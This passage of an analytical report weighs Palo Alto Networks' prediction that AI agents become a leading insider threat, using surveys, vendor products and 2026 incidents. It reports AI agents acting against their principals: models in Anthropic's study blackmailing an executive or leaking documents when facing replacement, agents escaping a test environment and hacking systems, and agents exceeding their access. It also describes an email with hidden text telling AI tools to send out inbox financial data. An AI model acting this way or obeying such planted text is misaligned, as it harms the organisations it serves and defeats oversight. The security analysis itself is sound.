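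### What Palo Alto Networks sells

The company had a large financial stake in identity security before it published its predictions. In July 2025 it announced that it would buy CyberArk, which specialises in controlling privileged accounts, and it completed the purchase on 11 February 2026. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Completes $25B Acquisition Of CyberArk For Identity Security Push* calls this by far the largest acquisition in the company's history. In the announcement by Palo Alto Networks (2026), chief executive Nikesh Arora said the company had "moved decisively" to buy CyberArk because of the coming wave of AI agents.

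On 12 May Palo Alto Networks launched Idira, an identity platform built on CyberArk's technology. It offers temporary access, called "zero standing privilege", which answers part of Rains's objection. Many existing CyberArk customers must buy additional licences to protect agents' identities (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). The other main product is Prisma AIRS, which includes runtime protection for AI. *Prisma AIRS AI Agent Security*, a company datasheet advertising the product, describes a scenario in which customers hire hundreds of employees with no way to stop them "if they go rogue", nearly the same image Whitmore uses in her warning.

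Sales of AI-specific protection are still small compared with the rest of the business. Prisma AIRS had reached $170 million in annual recurring revenue by November 2026, according to *Palo Alto Networks erreicht mit Prisma AIRS schon 170 Mio. USD jährliche* (2026), on the German site Finanzen.net. That is about 2% of the $9.1 billion total for the company's newer security products reported in *Palo Alto(PANW.US)Q4电话会* (2026), from the Chinese publication 金融界. Idira's revenue for the financial year was much larger, at $1.26 billion, calculated as if the company had owned CyberArk throughout, but this includes protection for people's accounts and ordinary software. The company therefore stands to gain from agents mostly through future sales. MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026) reports that in November Arora described securing them as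 an opportunity.

On 19 October 2026 Palo Alto Networks announced Cortex XDR One, which extends its protection of computers and other devices to the agents running on them. The company says the product can list agents and their tools, group an agent's actions into an audit trail and block forbidden actions before they happen. Frontier's *Palo Alto Networks Cortex XDR One Makes AI Agents an Endpoint Security* (2026) cautions that these are the vendor's descriptions, not backed by independent tests of the product.

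Microsoft expanded a competing product, Project Perception, at about the same time and called the risk "agentic insiders". Lagonsin (2026), in *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents*, reports Microsoft's argument that agents can depart from expected behaviour even when no attacker has compromised them. This addresses misaligned agents more directly than Whitmore did. Microsoft's remedy includes "Guardian Agents" that supervise other agents and intervene as the risk rises. But a guardian built on a language model may also be open to prompt injection if it reads the same malicious text. Microsoft's agreement with Whitmore is weak as outside evidence because Microsoft, too, sells the remedy.

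These interests don't make the advice wrong, but they are a reason to doubt the company's claim that its proposed layer will be "the only thing capable of stopping machine-speed attacks". Some of the most effective measures in the payments example require no new product. For instance, removing one permission stops the attack on the supplier's bank details, however fast the agent is.

### Independent guidance

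Organisations that don't sell these products also support Whitmore's advice on permissions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends "Least Agency". As ISACA explains it, this extends least privilege by restricting what each agent and tool can do, how often and where. It includes Whitmore's scoped tool permissions and adds a limit on frequency, like the one on the slower payments agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supports the same approach through David C's advice to plan for an injection that succeeds.

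An International Monetary Fund paper, mentioned in Biometric Update's *Palo Alto Networks launches Idira for human, machine and AI identities*, also warns that agents able to make payments expose gaps in customer identity checks and multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. A login check can show that the finance manager started a session, but not that the manager wanted each payment an agent then made.

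According to Whitmore, NIST, the US standards institute, had only begun work on "control overlays" for AI when she testified. These overlays adapt established security controls to a particular technology, which suggests that NIST, like Whitmore, expected many familiar controls to carry over to AI. NIST's work gives much weaker support to the company's claim, in the report Whitmore introduced, that a single unified platform is the "only viable fix" for governing AI.

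## Whether events in 2026 bear out the prediction

The forecast that Whitmore introduced contains several testable claims. Companies would adopt agents quickly, attackers would shift from targeting people to targeting agents, and agents would become a major insider threat or, in SC Media's headline, the leading one. Companies would widely buy tools to control agents, executives would face lawsuits over rogue agents' actions, and defenders would pull ahead of attackers. By early December 2026, the claim about rapid adoption had the most support, and the claim about defenders pulling ahead had the least.

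### How many agents companies have

Palo Alto Networks' press release quotes Whitmore as saying that "autonomous agents outnumber humans by 82:1". The introduction that Whitmore signed applies the same ratio to "machines and agents", and the first prediction applies it to machine identities. The press release links to CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1*, which reports a survey of 2,600 cybersecurity decision-makers at organisations with at least 500 employees. CyberArk reported 82 machine identities for every human and gave no separate figure for agents, so the survey supports the ratio only as the first prediction states it.

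The next edition, published after Palo Alto Networks acquired CyberArk, counts agents separately. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) reports 109 machine identities for each human, including 79 that belong to AI agents. This would make Whitmore's figure nearly right a few months late, but it leaves only 30 identities per person for all other software and devices. If most of the 82 in the earlier survey belonged to ordinary programs, their number per employee fell sharply within a year. That is hard to believe, since the respondents expected machine identities to grow by 77% over the next 12 months. More likely, they now call some of their older software "agents", or the two surveys asked different questions.

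The new figure also implies that a company of 1,000 people has 79,000 agent identities, a number few companies could verify. In another Palo Alto Networks survey, of 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries, only 9% of organisations could automatically find and classify AI that nobody was governing (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*).

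The predictions report also relied on an August 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% (Gartner, 2025). *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds* (Jackson, 2026) reports that two months earlier, Gartner had predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. The August forecast was for a larger share two years sooner, possibly because Gartner used a looser definition. The difference shows how much these numbers depend on what counts as an agent.

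The 2026 surveys don't settle whether Gartner was right, because they measure the share of organisations that use agents rather than the share of applications that contain them. In both of the Palo Alto Networks surveys, 99% of respondents said they used agents, but a company with one agent that summarises meetings counts as much as a company with thousands. Riley reports a more useful figure, which is that 73% said they let agents change code, the automated systems that release it, or live systems, where agents could do serious damage. The surveys come from a company that sells protection for agents, but they are good evidence that agents have spread widely among larger organisations.

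Jackson also reports Gartner's warning that companies could cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. That would slow adoption but might not reduce the risk, because a company that abandons an agent may leave the agent's credentials active.

### Whether attackers have turned from people to agents

Unit 42's annual report on the incidents it handles provides a baseline for this claim. Social engineering, or deceiving people into giving access, was the leading method of attack in the year to September 2025, accounting for a third of cases, according to *Report Shows Identity Remains Primary Entry Point for Attacks*. That period ended before the company made its prediction. The report came out in February 2026, so comparable figures for the following year will probably not appear until early 2027. Until then, the evidence consists of individual cases.

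The largest is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own account. In June an engineer on the team that looks after the wallets holding Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed the infection and replaced his computer and login details, but by then the attackers knew who his colleagues were. In September somebody posing as a director of a fake company contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews he downloaded a coding test containing malware.

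On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes and then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

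In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the only new thing about the hack was that the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI." The other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, were familiar and needed no AI model. Segal also calls this the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

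The theft supports the milder part of the warning, that AI with access inside a company can help an outsider. It counts against the claim that attackers would no longer make people their primary target, because these attackers went after people first and reached the AI tool through one of them. Neither account explains what the tool could do, whether it was an agent, or whether the attackers used prompt injection. They may not have needed prompt injection, since anyone who controls an engineer's computer can instruct the AI tools on it directly.

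The case also does not show an agent stealing faster than people can react. A script emptied the first wallets in four minutes, but the theft took five months to prepare, and Binance had nine days to notice the misuse of its AI tool before any money left.

Another case from 2026 relied more on agents, but they belonged to the attacker. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransom attack that Unit 42 investigated. The attacker broke in through a public API endpoint, a point where outside software can connect, and then used agents to map the network and take source code and top-level credentials. The attacker also had an agent leave behind an 80-page audit of the victim's weaknesses. The operation took under 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. This bears out what Whitmore told Congress in 2025 about attackers'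 speed, but the attacker did not use the victim's own agents.

There is some evidence that criminals have started writing for AI agents as well as for people. Rob Juncker, chief product officer at the email security company Mimecast, told a 2026 conference about an email his company had received with white text on a white background. The text said the message was harmless and instructed any AI tool reading it to collect financial information from the inbox and send it to an outside address. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* describes this as an attempt and mentions no resulting loss. The email used nearly the same trick as the invoice in the payments example.

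In these cases attackers have added AI tools to their list of targets, but they haven't stopped targeting people.

### Agents compared with human insiders

The available surveys don't compare the harm agents cause with the harm people cause, so they don't establish whether agents are the leading insider threat. Ponemon research cited by TechTarget attributed 53% of insider incidents to negligence or error, 27% to malicious intent and 20% to compromised or manipulated users. Those categories add up to 100%, and none is specifically for agents. TechTarget also cites a Cybersecurity Insiders survey, which found that 90% of organisations had experienced an insider incident in the past year. The article gives no sample size for either.

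For Palo Alto Networks' identity survey, the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 2,930 decision-makers in March and April 2026. Nine in ten of their organisations had suffered a breach involving identities within a year, but this figure doesn't show how many of the breaches involved agents. It also counts organisations with one minor breach the same as those with a ruinous one.

Surveys may also record incidents caused by agents under existing categories. Juncker described an employee who gave a research agent their own login. The agent copied the organisation's entire file store to an outside cloud account, and kept running after the employee left because nobody had disabled the login. A survey might well record this as an employee's negligence. At another company, Juncker said, marketing agents with wide access and no supervision sent customer data to the wrong clients and copied competitors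 into emails. Both stories match what Whitmore calls the superuser problem, and neither involves an attacker. Juncker didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check the stories.

Gartner forecasts that through 2028 at least 80% of unauthorised agent transactions will come from breaches of internal policy, including "misguided AI behavior", and not from malicious attacks. Silverfort, a company that sells identity security, quotes the forecast in its blog post *After his eighth RSAC Conference, a CISO shares what’s changing*.

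Gartner puts less emphasis on hijacked agents than Whitmore does, but the two views can both be right because Gartner counts transactions, not losses. Suppose a payments agent makes 1,000 unauthorised payments in a year. If 800 are mistakes that cost $100 each to correct, and 200 send $10,000 each to criminals, the mistakes cost $80,000 and the attacks cost $2 million. Attacks would account for a fifth of the payments but 96% of the losses. Still, a company that accepts Gartner's forecast has good reason to fix its permissions and policies before it buys a filter for malicious instructions, because the filter would not stop most unauthorised transactions.

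Other specialists share Whitmore's concern, though not in direct response to her. Marshall Heilman, chief executive of DTEX Systems, published *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise’s Most Dangerous Insider* (2026) in SecurityInfoWatch in the same month as Whitmore's interview with The Register. He says the threat is "not a new category" but a magnified form of a risk that companies already know. If he is right, companies could extend the programmes they use to notice unusual behaviour by staff, for which DTEX sells software, and would have less need for the new class of tools that Palo Alto Networks predicted.

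Juncker made at least as strong a claim as Whitmore by calling AI "the ultimate insider". According to Jackson, the head of the identity company BeyondID had already said in 2025 that AI was "acting like a user". None of these people mentions Whitmore or rejects the insider label, although Heilman comes closest to rejecting it by denying that it describes anything new. Their agreement adds little independent support because they all work for companies that sell security products or services.

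### Controls and lawsuits

Palo Alto Networks predicted "wide-scale" adoption of tools that find agents, test them and block attacks on them while they run. Its own surveys suggest that most organisations still lacked important parts of this protection in 2026.

| What organisations do or can do | Share | Survey by Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor agents' behaviour or revoke their credentials | 36% to 45%, depending on the control and the type of agent | Identity security, March–April 2026 |
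| Monitor AI behaviour in live systems | 36% | Cloud security, November 2026 |
| Detect prompt injection | 30% | Cloud security, November 2026 |
| Automatically find and classify ungoverned AI | 9% | Cloud security, November 2026 |

A vendor has an interest in finding such gaps. But the respondents also had reasons to make their organisations look good, and they were far more confident than their own answers justified. In the identity survey, 91% believed they could quickly contain a compromised agent. Senior people may be especially optimistic. Among top executives, 54% thought their organisation was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, but 61% of the practitioners who do the work disagreed. Top executives and senior managers made up about 86% of the sample, so the averages could understate the problem.

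Riley's account of the cloud survey shows what the missing controls mean after an attack. Two in five organisations could not reconstruct what an agent had done, and 53% logged agents' activity under a developer's identity. Organisations took an average of 2.5 days to withdraw or replace compromised developer credentials and similar secrets. If the payments agent could keep paying for that long, its ceiling would be

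60 payments an hour × 60 hours × $10,000 = $36 million,

or 15 times the loss in the original four-hour example. A company could reduce this by switching the agent off before dealing with its credentials.

It is hard to say how much has changed since the prediction, because no earlier survey asked the same questions. BeyondID's 2025 survey of US technology leaders found that 30% regularly mapped non-human identities to critical assets, but that is a different control. Vendors have brought out products, and Jackson mentions an identity system for agents from Microsoft and software from Exabeam that looks for unusual behaviour by agents. Sales of Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' own runtime protection, are small, which is consistent with the surveys. A market for agent controls exists, but the wide adoption of runtime protection that the company predicted had not happened by November.

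The company also predicted the first major lawsuits "holding executives personally liable" for the actions of rogue agents. No such suit appears in the accounts of the Binance theft or the other incidents, but this is weak evidence that nobody has filed one, because those accounts are about how the incidents happened. The wording also leaves it unclear whether filing a suit would fulfill the prediction or a court must find against the executive. A final judgment within the year was unlikely, because victims must first discover the harm and bring a case. Binance has promised to cover all its customers' losses, which removes one reason to sue over the largest incident.

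### The "Year of the Defender"

In August 2026 Unit 42, the team Whitmore used to lead, said AI had moved the advantage from defenders to attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). This contradicted the company's most optimistic prediction. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, said companies were "ill-equipped" to detect and respond to attacks at machine speed. In April the team had expected attackers to have capabilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model within a year. Five months later, Rubin said, the first such attacks were appearing.

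Rubin's colleague Sherrod DeGrippo was slightly more cautious. DeGrippo said attackers were using AI at every stage, but "piece by piece", and agents were not quite carrying out attacks from start to finish yet. The identity survey, citing Unit 42's incident report, puts the fastest real intrusions at 72 minutes from entry to data theft, nearly three times the 25 minutes Whitmore had quoted from a simulation.

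Unit 42's judgement is limited because its investigators mostly see attacks that succeeded. An attack that a company's software blocks in seconds may never reach them. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026, but most of the public record concerns the one that got through. Unit 42 also has something to sell, as its parent company does when it predicts that defenders will win. Even so, the assessment deserves more weight than the forecast because it draws on what happened during the year and contradicts the company's slogan.

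The predictions report proposed two signs of success: insurance discounts for autonomous security centres, and an autonomous platform stopping a major attack. In the identity survey, 98% of respondents had considered insurers' requirements when investing in identity security. This shows that insurers are demanding better controls, perhaps because they expect more claims, but not that they are rewarding companies for removing people from the security centre. Neither Kapko nor Cruz and colleagues describe an autonomous platform stopping an attack of the predicted kind.

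### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

The company's scenario begins with an adversary, but some evidence of danger from agents involves misaligned ones. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) discussed AI models as potential insider threats about five months before the predictions appeared. Its researchers gave 16 models access to email in fictional companies. Some models blackmailed an executive or leaked documents when they faced replacement or when their assigned company's goals conflicted with their own. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

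A serious case has since occurred outside the laboratory. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's agents caused an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic had also disclosed that agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. Hugging Face was attacked from outside, but OpenAI's position was closer to that of a company whose employee uses its equipment to break into another firm. Whitmore's warning, which concerns companies' own data and money, hardly covers that danger.

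It is unclear whether Palo Alto Networks has since widened its warning to cover agents that stray without anyone compromising them. *Palo Alto Networks expands AI agent security project* (Lagonsin, 2026) attributes Project Perception to the company, along with the argument that "agentic insiders" can stray in this way, but Lagonsin's other article attributes both to Microsoft.
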